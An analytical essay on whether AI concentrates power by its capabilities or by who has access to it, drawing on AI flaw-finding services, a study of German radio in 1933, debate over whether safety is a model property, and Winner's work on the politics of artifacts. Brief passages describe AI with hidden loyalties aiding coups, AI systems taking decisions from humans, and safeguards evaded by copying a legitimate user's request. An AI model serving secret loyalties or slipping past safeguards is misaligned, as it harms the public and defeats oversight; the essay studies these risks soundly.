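# Whether AI concentrates power through its capabilities or through who has access to them

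## What "power-concentrating" means, and what capability, access and oversight are

Some people who want to steer AI research sort capabilities by their likely effect on the distribution of power. They call a capability "power-concentrating" if they expect it to help a few actors prevail over everyone else, and "power-distributing" if they expect it to help many actors resist domination. The aim is for researchers, funders and governments to speed up power-distributing capabilities and hold back power-concentrating ones. But the same capability can seem to fit both labels, depending on who has it.

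Language models, for example, have become good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its owner never meant to allow. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept one of them, Mythos, from public release because it is so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and offered it to selected institutions to help them build defences. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is apparently using it to attack, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*.

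In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that looks for flaws in open-source software and sends its findings to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The scans run on the company's strongest models, including Mythos, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Not every maintainer can get these scans yet, because core maintainers have to apply and Anthropic assesses each application, favoring established projects that matter to infrastructure and security, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

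If only one agency can use a model to find software flaws, it can build a private stock of ways into other people's computers, each of which works only until someone else finds and repairs the flaw. If every software maintainer can use the model too, they can repair the flaws they find, which shrinks the agency's stock. People may therefore disagree about whether the same model's ability to find flaws concentrates power or does the opposite, depending on whether they are thinking of the NSA or the maintainers.

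Before language models were involved, a single flaw in Microsoft's software similarly was first an intelligence asset, then a repair job for Microsoft, then a weapon anyone could use. The NSA had a hacking tool, EternalBlue, that exploited the flaw. When the agency realised that a group known as the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch. The Shadow Brokers then exposed the flaw on the internet, and the WannaCry attack a month later could hurt only unpatched machines, according to *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website.

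### Power, and a concentration of it

Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A concentration of power is a rise in the share of decisions that a few actors can impose on others without their consent, which can be measured with an index computed from the actors' shares. Because concentration depends on shares, a tool that makes every government and firm twice as effective may change a lot but need not concentrate power.

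Power can also shift without becoming more concentrated. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, describes how the printing press helped to shift power from the church towards city merchants, and how factory machines shifted it from landowners towards capitalists. Whether either change concentrated power depends on how many merchants or capitalists ended up making the decisions, and over how much of life, compared with the bishops and landlords before them. If ten generals replace ten ministers and take over exactly their remit, power has shifted but is just as concentrated as before. If a great many AI systems with different aims took decisions away from humans, the result could be a disaster for humans, but it would concentrate power only if a few of those systems came to dominate the rest.

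How much concentration counts as "power-concentrating" is partly a matter of choice. Hadshar is concerned with a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup falls short of that standard, because no single institution today makes all of those decisions. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI lets a small group acquire power, the group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Both definitions describe extreme cases, but a lower threshold is more useful for sorting capabilities, since we would presumably want to include a capability that takes a small group a quarter of the way to such an extreme.

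### What keeps power spread out

Power is already very unequal. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But even the most powerful actors face limits, which Hadshar, working from a suggestion by Nora Ammann, groups into formal checks, checks on hard power and soft checks.

The formal checks include law and elections. The checks on hard power exist because money, weapons and the ability to earn a living are to some extent spread among many people, who can push back against an actor who overreaches. The soft checks are people's access to information and the fact that truth is often more convincing than lies. All of these checks are partial, and they depend on each other. For example, a court order does little to restrain a ruler who controls the army and the newspapers. Hadshar therefore expects that losing one check makes it easier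 to lose the rest.

AI could weaken formal, hard-power and soft checks in different ways. Formal checks could fall suddenly in a coup, weaken over years, or come too late if events move much faster than election cycles. Hard-power checks depend heavily on labour. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, and an AI workforce might remove that need. Soft checks could weaken if very persuasive systems arrive before people have any defence against them. It is uncertain how strong these effects will be, and 80,000 Hours calls interference with people's understanding the least studied of the dynamics it describes.

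The general worry is that people built the existing checks for a world of roughly comparable abilities. In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar doubted that institutions that developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI speed without anyone's effort. In her notes on checks and balances, she finds it more accurate to say that checks prevent *unchecked* power than that they stop any single actor from having too much power. This distinction matters for the label "power-concentrating" because an agency with a large stock of software flaws and a strict reviewer is in a different position from one with the same stock and no reviewer, though both can break into the same machines.

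### Four places where the effect could lie

When an AI system changes who can impose decisions on whom, the change could come from the system's capabilities, its behaviour, who has access to it or how it is overseen.

*Capability* is what a system can do when used well, regardless of who uses it. For example, a system that can find a security flaw in a web browser has that capability whether a spy or a volunteer is using it.

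*Model behaviour* means whose instructions the system follows and what it refuses to do, as set by its developer's training or instructions. A model that finds flaws but refuses to write attacks has a different effect from one that does both on request, even if the two are equally skilled.

*Access* is who may use the capability, in what quantity and on what terms. The same capability may be available to one holder, a vetted group or the general public. A maintainer who gets an occasional scan has less access than an agency that can run the model all day on thousands of targets.

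*Oversight* is the ability of others to see how someone uses a system and to stop or punish that use. The US government has such a procedure for software flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials consider whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, defends the process as a good one with loopholes that need closing. A formal process can still miss flaws it is meant to review. One batch of exploits that the Shadow Brokers released dated from 2013 and would never have gone through the process in its later form.

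*Deployment* means the setting and tasks in which people actually use a system. It is easily confused with access, but the flaw-finding case shows how they differ. The capability seems real. Help Net Security reported that when penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic counted 85 that met its criteria for disclosure, 11 that were genuine but duplicates, and one that was invalid. Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff could review only about 6,000 by hand. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into Project Glasswing, the company's earlier programme for finding flaws with Claude, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 fixed. Flaws stay open when maintainers know about them but have no time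 to repair them, so the earlier picture of maintainers steadily emptying the agency's stock assumes a good deal of human labour that a change in access does not supply.

Writers draw the lines between capability, access and oversight in different places. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, names three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people. The first two concern model behaviour, and the paper's recommended remedies include more oversight of the leading AI projects. Stead and Hobbs instead list a system with "specific loyalties" as one way access to software becomes uneven. This has some merit, since a model that secretly serves one person is in effect that person's even if millions use it. But loyalty and access are better treated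 separately because they need different remedies. Giving more people accounts would not remove a hidden loyalty, nor would making a model perfectly loyal and honest end a monopoly.

Stead and Hobbs also describe a category called asymmetric advantage, which is not only a matter of access. Their examples include a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures nearly all of the economic benefit. If such cases are common, wide access will not be enough to keep power spread out.

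### Concentrated in what respect?

People sometimes agree on all the facts about AI but disagree about whether it is concentrating power. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, attributes this to the word "concentrated" being used for three different things. *Development* is concentrated when a few organisations build most of the leading models. *Provision of services* is concentrated when a few companies host the models and sell their use. *Control* is concentrated when a few people decide what the systems do, and it can range from a single president commanding every major AI system to billions of users each directing their own.

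Barnett's main claim is that each dimension can vary independently of the others. A few developers could license their models to hundreds of independent hosts, or a few hosts could dominate the market while leaving customers free to adapt the models and use them as they like. In 2024 he judged that development was concentrating, saw moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, and thought control was still fairly diffuse. His view of provision fits more recent figures from Stead and Hobbs, who report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

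OSS Scanner is more concentrated in some dimensions than in others. Anthropic builds the models and runs the scans, so development and provision are concentrated in one company. Control is more mixed. Anthropic decides who can join, but maintainers can say what to test, which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity, and they can leave whenever they want.

Power can be concentrated on one of Barnett's dimensions and diffuse on another, but that difference may not last. A user who directs a model through someone else's servers has control only as long as the provider allows it, unless contracts and law protect the user roughly as they protect a depositor against a bank. Barnett was mostly interested in a different danger, that all powerful AI systems might come to act as one agent with one goal, and diffuse control is reassuring about that danger. It is reassuring about the distribution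 of power among humans only if users could keep their control in a dispute with the provider. That depends on oversight, which his scheme does not treat as a separate dimension.

### Differential technological development, and the need for a criterion

The idea of sorting capabilities has an older source in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which proposed *differential technological development*. Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because there are too many independent powers for a watertight ban. With some technologies, such as destructive self-replicating machines, a single breach could be the end of humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so he thought they should delay the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that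 reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers can attack with it.

EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom offered differential technological development as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later explored, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, when and how such a policy might be viable. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, disputes the premise about bans, comparing them to a lock that is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. The larger problem is that speeding up good technologies and delaying bad ones requires knowing which are which, while slowing everything equally does not.

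Bostrom's own sorting of technologies already depended partly on who holds them. He wrote that advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they are an advantage. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it helps to enforce regulations. Nielsen finds this remarkable, since so many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and he gives other examples on which thoughtful people disagree. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. A vaccine protects whoever gets it but becomes close to a weapon when one side withholds it from the other. Nielsen thinks some technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, plainly reduce risk. But the long-run effects of new technologies, which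 the idea was meant to help with, are harder to judge, and for these he recommends repeated, independent re-evaluation over any fixed list.

Bostrom sorted technologies by their risk to humanity's survival, and sorting them by their effect on power looks even harder. Fire-resistant cladding makes a building safer whoever owns the one next door, but the power one actor gains from discovering flaws depends on what everyone else can find and fix. Funders also have to decide which capability to support before it exists, and often before anyone knows who will have it, what the model will refuse to do or who will oversee its use.

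This leaves two questions. The first is whether "power-concentrating" can describe a capability, or only an arrangement for holding one. The label has at least four readings, and some may make sense even if others don't. The second is what to do if most of the effect does come from access. A funder who holds back research on flaw discovery because of what one agency might do with it also keeps it from the maintainers. It may be better to let the research continue and try to influence who gets the results.

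## The case for access: one technology with opposite effects in different hands

People who think the label "power-concentrating" describes an access arrangement have a short argument for their view. Take one technology and change only who holds it. If power becomes more concentrated in one pair of hands and less concentrated in another, the technology by itself can't be what concentrates power, because it was the same technology both times. The steps are:

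1. If "power-concentrating" describes a technology alone, then the technology shifts power in the same direction whoever holds it.
2. For at least one technology, a change of holder was enough to reverse the direction.
3. So for that technology, the label does not describe the technology alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it remains to be shown that the second premise is true of any technology. The word "alone" also leaves a lot open. Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, but this still depends heavily on the chemistry of salt. Likewise, a technology might greatly affect how far power shifts even if the holder determines the direction. The argument therefore falls well short of the neutrality thesis, the philosophical claim that technologies carry no values or political tendencies apart from those of their users.

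The second premise is also hard to test because much else usually changes when a tool changes hands. Rebels who capture a government's artillery have different soldiers and different enemies, so we can learn little about the guns from a different result. A good test requires a case in which the holder changes quickly while the technology and the people it reaches stay roughly the same.

### German radio before and after January 1933

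The Nazis gained control of Germany's radio stations on 30 January 1933, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) measured how radio affected support for the Nazis before and after that date. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed later that year that the party could not have taken power without radio. But he had reason to exaggerate the power of propaganda, and some historians think it added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise.

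Political content on German radio went through three phases. From 1926 a regulation banned it. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum to repudiate the reparations Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's parliamentary democracy, responded by broadcasting political news slanted in its own favour, and it kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely. Hitler then gained control of the stations when he became chancellor. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio four times in the previous ten years. In the five-week campaign for the March 1933 election they appeared 28 times. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke 16 times.

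Comparing places that had radio with places that didn't would not isolate radio's effect on votes, because broadcasters put transmitters in big cities to reach the most listeners, and people in big cities may vote differently anyway. Adena and colleagues therefore predicted the strength of the radio signal in each of 958 districts from the location, frequency and power of the transmitters, using a standard model of how terrain affects reception. They also had local subscription rates for 1931 to 1933. Because broadcasters kept adding and upgrading transmitters, the signal in a given district changed between elections, so the researchers could compare each district with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything about a place that stayed constant, such as its religion. They also checked for an apparent effect of radio on outcomes from before the stations carried political news,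 and found none. Such an effect would have suggested that the districts with good reception were different to begin with.

Radio hurt the Nazis while the Weimar government ran the stations and helped them once Hitler's government did. The party won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 22.3% without radio during the campaign. That would have put it close behind the Social Democrats, who had 24.5%, and might have given it more say over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930. In March 1933 the party won 43.9%, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 41.0% if radio had gone off the air in January.

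The reversal took five weeks. The 2.9 points are about a quarter of what the Nazi Party gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933. This is a large effect for such a short campaign, especially one aimed mainly at uneducated workers, who seldom owned a radio. Even in 1934, only a third of German households had one.

Other measures followed the same pattern as the votes. Pro-Weimar radio lowered support for the 1929 referendum and raised the vote for President Hindenburg when Hitler ran against him in 1932. Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership before the Nazis controlled broadcasting, but raised membership in 1933. Places with radio had less discrimination against Jews before 1933 and more afterwards, though the earlier estimates are imprecise.

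It helps the study's design that the Nazis did not gain control of the stations through a surge of support in places with good reception. The party's share of the vote had just fallen from 37.3% in July 1932 to 33.1% in November, and Hitler became chancellor through a miscalculation in the negotiations between Hindenburg and the former chancellor Franz von Papen.

The evidence for the positive effect is weaker than for the negative one. The negative effect shows up across three elections between 1930 and 1932, but the positive one rests mainly on a single, very unusual election. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders, and terror began to spread. If intimidation was worse in districts with good reception, comparing each district with its own past would not remove its influence, because the intimidation was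 new. The researchers' other tests make such a hidden difference less likely but can't rule it out.

The technology also changed somewhat, as the share of the population living in areas with high-quality reception grew from 31% in 1927 to 70% by 1934. A bigger network should make an effect larger, but it's hard to see how it could turn a loss for the Nazis into a gain. The change in who ran the stations explains the reversal much better.

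### Reversed for the party, constant for the office

These results seem to support the second premise, but they can be described another way. Radio hurt the Nazis when their opponents governed and helped them when they governed themselves, so its effect on the party reversed, but both times it served the government, which ran the transmitters. Someone who thinks that "power-concentrating" can describe a technology could therefore reply that radio had a consistent tendency to strengthen the government of the day.

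Neither description fully addresses the concentration of power, because a government can gain votes and still have to face courts, coalition partners and the next election. Whether radio concentrated power depends on what the extra support allowed each government to do. Under Weimar, radio helped to hold back the Nazis. In March 1933, it contributed to their election victory, after which the Nazis, in coalition with two other parties, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government issue decrees without consulting parliament. By that summer the Nazis had outlawed every other party, ending competitive elections. Nobody can show that 2.9 points made the difference, and Adena and colleagues call the effect of radio modest but important. Still, radio seems to have worked against an extreme concentration of power in 1930 and in favour of one in 1933. The description by party is therefore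 the better guide on this question, but only because the parties had such different plans for the office.

The description by office still captures something that the description by party misses, because the Weimar governments also restricted their opponents' access to radio. In the presidential campaign of spring 1932, only Hindenburg got airtime. That summer, when Papen was trying to get closer to the Nazis, they got three appearances, against 16 for the government. By the November campaign he had given up trying, and they got none. In the second half of 1932, the government also placed the regional broadcasting companies, which had originally controlled their own programmes, under the Interior Ministry and ordered all of them to carry a daily "Government Hour". The Weimar governments thus built a centralised network, partly to keep extremists off the air, and Hitler took it over when he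 became chancellor. If the stations had stayed under separate control, he would presumably have needed longer to bring them into line.

Access explains who gained from radio at any given time, but access was tied to an office, so a single appointment was enough to reverse the whole network's effect. An arrangement that looks protective under one government may be very dangerous under the next, even if the rules about who may broadcast stay the same.

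We can't tell from the study whether radio favours governments by its nature. It compares two governments that both controlled the stations and shut out some of their rivals. Access was narrower in 1933, when the Nazis shared airtime only with their coalition partner, than in 1930, when every major party except the Nazis and the Communists had it. Throughout the period, Germany lacked a large number of independent stations open to all parties. It came closest in the campaign of May 1924, when a news agency gave five parties fifteen minutes each, but radio had only 16,000 subscribers then, far too few to have much effect on an election. So perhaps radio helped the government because one transmitter reaches many listeners who can't answer back, or perhaps only because the German state ran the stations. To separate these explanations, we would need to see radio's effects when access is wide.

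A further problem with attributing the effect to access is that it still reversed from place to place after the Nazis had consolidated their power, when control of radio no longer changed hands. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts increased both the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans, and the number of antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The increases were largest in places with a long history of antisemitism, measured partly by whether a pogrom had taken place there during the Black Death. But in places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, broadcasts reduced both numbers. The researchers suggest that listeners who didn't believe the message may have thought worse of the regime for sending it.

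Here the technology, the holder and the message were the same, and only the audience differed. By the original argument's reasoning, the effect therefore did not depend on the holder alone either. The same reasoning can be used against any single factor, as long as changing some other factor reverses the effect. It gives us equally good reason to reject "radio concentrates power" and "access concentrates power" as complete statements.

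What an AI system is used for also matters. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the same system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another. The paper allows that AI technologies may be fundamentally neutral, but adds that significant asymmetries can still emerge between their offensive and defensive uses. If so, to predict which way a system will shift power, we need to know what it is being used for as well as who holds it.

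### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the misuse of AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue against the assumption that someone can tell whether a model is safe by examining it alone. They see this assumption behind red teaming, in which developers look for a model's dangerous behaviours before release, and behind policymakers' search for a threshold of training computation above which a model counts as risky.

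Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the webpage behind the link, which the attacker does not need to show to the model that writes the email. To make sure a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, which would also rule out marketing and many other harmless uses.

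The other examples work the same way. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a disinformation campaign, because the campaigners could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

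They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. The same goes for memorised copyrighted text. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on its flawed legal or medical advice.

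The central step of this argument applies to power as well as misuse. The same output can serve very different users. For example, a report of a flaw in a web browser contains the same text whether it goes to an intelligence agency or to the browser's maintainers. If anything, the missing context is harder to supply in the case of power. A model could conceivably be given the webpage behind a phishing link, but whether a flaw report concentrates power depends on who else has found the flaw, how fast the maintainers can repair it and whether anyone reviews what the agency does. Because concentration depends on how much power each party has relative to others, even complete information about one user, including their intentions, would not be enough.

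A later paper, *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026), formalizes the point about missing context. A safeguard has to allow or block an answer before anyone has used it, and an attacker can copy a legitimate professional's request and the conversation leading up to it. In the simplest case, the two inputs are identical, so a safeguard that lets through nine in ten of the professional's requests also lets through nine in ten of the attacker's. The developer can block more of the attacker's requests only by blocking more of the professional's. The paper derives a lower bound on the help attackers can get, in the worst case, from a model that keeps giving useful answers. It concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot all coexist.

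The result applies to evidence that an attacker can copy, so one possible solution is to ask for evidence that is hard to copy, such as a verified identity. But this gives up open access, and it can worsen the concentration of power by giving whoever does the verifying a say over who gets the capability. For example, when Anthropic assesses maintainers' applications for its strongest scans, it may well reduce misuse, but it also decides which projects get the help.

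Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument carry over less well. They want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its outputs. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They add that a company hosting a closed model can monitor how people use it, and that the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some attackers. These defences depend on being run by someone who isn't misusing the model and is strong enough to stop whoever is. An email provider can block a scammer, but a government or AI company that misuses a model may be in charge of the defences itself. The threat of prosecution may deter hackers, but the Nazi government used it against people who listened to foreign radio.

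Power can also become concentrated without the kind of harmful act that misuse usually involves. Suppose a company with exclusive access to a very capable model uses it only for ordinary work, such as designing products and negotiating with suppliers, and does this so well that its competitors disappear. A scanner for malicious webpages would not detect this, because no such webpage is involved.

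Publishing a model also affects safety and power differently. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if safety mostly lies outside the model, open and closed release might not differ much in safety, and people should compare them separately for each kind of misuse. For power, the difference is large almost by definition, because the choice determines who holds the model. Narayanan and Kapoor do endorse the cybersecurity community's general conclusion that it is better for everyone to have offensive capabilities than for only attackers to have them, and this applies directly to power.

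One of their estimates shows why capability still matters. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software vulnerabilities, compared with the tools people already had. That may have been right at the time, but models have since become much better at finding flaws, as their CyberGym scores show. The estimate would need to be redone for any open model that came close to the current leaders, even if the terms of its release were the same. Unlike in the radio case, access stays fixed here, and the effect may change because the capability does.

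### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor a few weeks later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought they made a number of important points and some incorrect ones. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, and at other times on the wider system or the context in which people deploy it. He says that working out which is best takes skill and careful consideration, and he finds blanket statements that exclude one or the other unhelpful.

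The two arguments are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell from the model alone whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe claims that changing the model can sometimes make things safer. These can both be true, as the example that Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew shows. A model can't determine whether the subject of an intimate image consented, but Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should make models refuse all such images, because users lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails. Any real disagreement is therefore about how many legitimate requests a developer should be willing to refuse in order to stop a harmful one. That is hard to settle for all cases at once, which favours O'Keefe's more cautious claim.

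O'Keefe has since returned to both access and model behaviour. Two weeks after his reply, his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, published a post whose title states that widespread access to defence-dominant technologies (those that favour the defender) can still increase risk. In May 2025 he announced a working paper on "law-following AI", written with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. Making an AI system follow the law even when its user tells it not to would be a safety intervention on the model.

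Interventions such as a model's refusals may be more useful against the concentration of power than against phishing. An email scanner protects people only while someone independent runs it, whereas a model's refusals still apply when the people they might restrain are the ones using it. A radio transmitter has no comparable safeguard and broadcasts whatever a minister says.

However, a powerful holder may be able to change a model that refuses its orders. The staff of Germany's radio stations could also refuse. After the March 1933 election, the Nazis replaced all the employees they considered potentially unreliable, but Adena and colleagues report that the Nazis did not fully control radio until the autumn. A government that had a model's parameters and the skill to retrain it might need less time.

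## Whether a tool can favour concentrated power by its nature

The same radio stations helped the Nazis' opponents and then the Nazis, but other tools may be less adaptable. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies have political properties of their own. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He was responding to the maxim that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. Winner thought the maxim was a useful reply to people who write as if computers reshaped society unaided, but taken literally, it implies that once we know who was behind a machine, studying the machine can teach us nothing more.

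Winner claimed that people can settle a dispute through the way they design or arrange a device. He also made the bolder claim that some technologies are inherently political, meaning that a society also takes on a certain kind of order when it adopts them.

### Disputes that a design settles

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added moulding machines to the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were largely untested and made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick was fighting his skilled moulders' union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. Winner takes this history from Robert Ozanne, a historian of the company's labour relations, and concludes that efficiency alone can't explain why McCormick installed the machines.

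A device can also shift power when nobody meant it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, no one had ever claimed that the harvester was developed as a plot to bring about these changes.

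The harvester's effect is hard to explain by access alone. Winner mentions no rule that stopped small growers from buying one. They presumably had too little land to make it profitable, so being allowed to use the machine did little for them.

Even so, Winner counts technologies like these as flexible, because someone could have built or arranged a similar device with very different results. He separates the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, which can matter just as much. When Winner was writing, the historian David Noble was studying two systems for automating machine tools. Their basic parts were similar, but the choice between them greatly affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor. A funder who treated "automated machining" as one capability would have overlooked that choice.

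### The story of the low bridges

Winner's best-known example is a set of about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses wanted the bridges low to keep out poor and black people, who mostly travelled by public transport. One result was limited access for them to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

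The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found the evidence for this story thin. Caro's account of the bridges rests on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a couple of the bridges and guessed the rest. Joerges could find no earlier source for the motive. He also learned that parkways across the United States excluded buses and trucks, with apparently one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to. Jones Beach stayed white even though people without cars had other routes to the Long Island beaches.

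Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", but he thinks the power of built things lies in who has the right to use them, and that their physical form decides what people can do only rarely and in trivial ways. This is close to the view that power depends on who has access. When two critics answered him, Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account, so his article should not count as a verdict on what Moses intended. Bruno Latour, in an essay in Domus (2022), doubts that anyone can infer a designer's intention from a design. His example is the back stairs in Paris apartment buildings, which architects added to keep servants away from their employers, without foreseeing that students would one day use them.

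For the distribution of power, the bridges' effects matter more than Moses's intentions. While the ban on buses stood, the bridges had very little effect, since no bus was supposed to be there. But if the state had lifted the ban, a twelve-foot bus still could not have passed under the lowest bridges, and raising two hundred bridges takes much longer than changing a rule. Joerges therefore seems right about this case but too sweeping in general, because the bridges' height could have mattered a lot in circumstances that did not arise.

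### Requiring an order, or only suiting it

Winner's bolder claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a technology *requires* certain social relations to work, as a practical rather than logical necessity, roughly as a car requires wheels. Winner's example is a remark by the writer Jerry Mander that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants also accepts a technical, industrial and military elite, because nobody else could run them. In the weak form, a technology is *more compatible* with some social relations than with others. Many advocates of solar energy argued that it suits a democratic and egalitarian society, though not that it requires one, because it makes sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units that local people can understand and control.

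Winner adds that these relations may be internal or external to the technical system. Friedrich Engels, arguing against anarchists in 1872, held that a cotton mill needs strict discipline even if the workers own it, because the steam engine sets the hours. His claim was about relations inside the mill, and he treated whether the surrounding country must also become more authoritarian as a separate question.

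The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of an inherently political technology. He argues that something so lethal needs a rigid chain of command, whatever kind of government owns it. This is convincing, but the requirement applies to how the bomb is controlled, not to how the rest of society is governed. A democracy can keep its missile crews under strict orders and still hold elections, so a hierarchy around the bomb need not give a few people a larger share of the decisions that affect everyone else. Winner also says that democracies have to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of political life, which implies that they have some chance of succeeding.

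Winner describes one way the spillover could happen. If power companies used plutonium as fuel, thieves or terrorists might steal it, and governments would have a reason to vet, watch and wiretap workers and ordinary citizens. The legal scholar Russell Ayres predicted that pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive would grow with the quantity of plutonium. But this is a forecast about how officials and voters would respond to a danger, and they might respond differently. France has recycled plutonium for decades and still has free elections. Winner concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense in a world where people make and maintain the systems, but he expects that arguments from practical necessity will tend to win once the plants are running.

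He does not accept the solar advocates' claim as it stands either. In his view, the social effects of renewable energy will depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people build around it. The oldest example in this literature, the ship that needs one captain and an obedient crew, is a plausible case of the strong claim, but near the end of the essay he puts a condition on it. A ship may well need them at sea, but when it is out of service at the dock, it needs only a caretaker.

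### Orwell on the price of weapons

George Orwell proposed in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be ages of despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He therefore called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

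George Orwell's example of a democratic weapon was the musket. It was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it, and it was cheap and easy to smuggle. He thought every development after that had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three could in 1945.

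Orwell said that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is no answer to it. He thought an atom bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or might have "plunged us back into barbarism". Since the bomb was very expensive, he expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly not to bomb one another and to rule everybody else, leaving subject peoples with even less hope.

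The forecast was half right. The great powers did not use the bomb on one another, but most European colonies became independent over the next thirty years, often after their inhabitants fought wars with the cheap rifles Orwell had praised. So the most expensive weapon of an age may not decide most of its conflicts.

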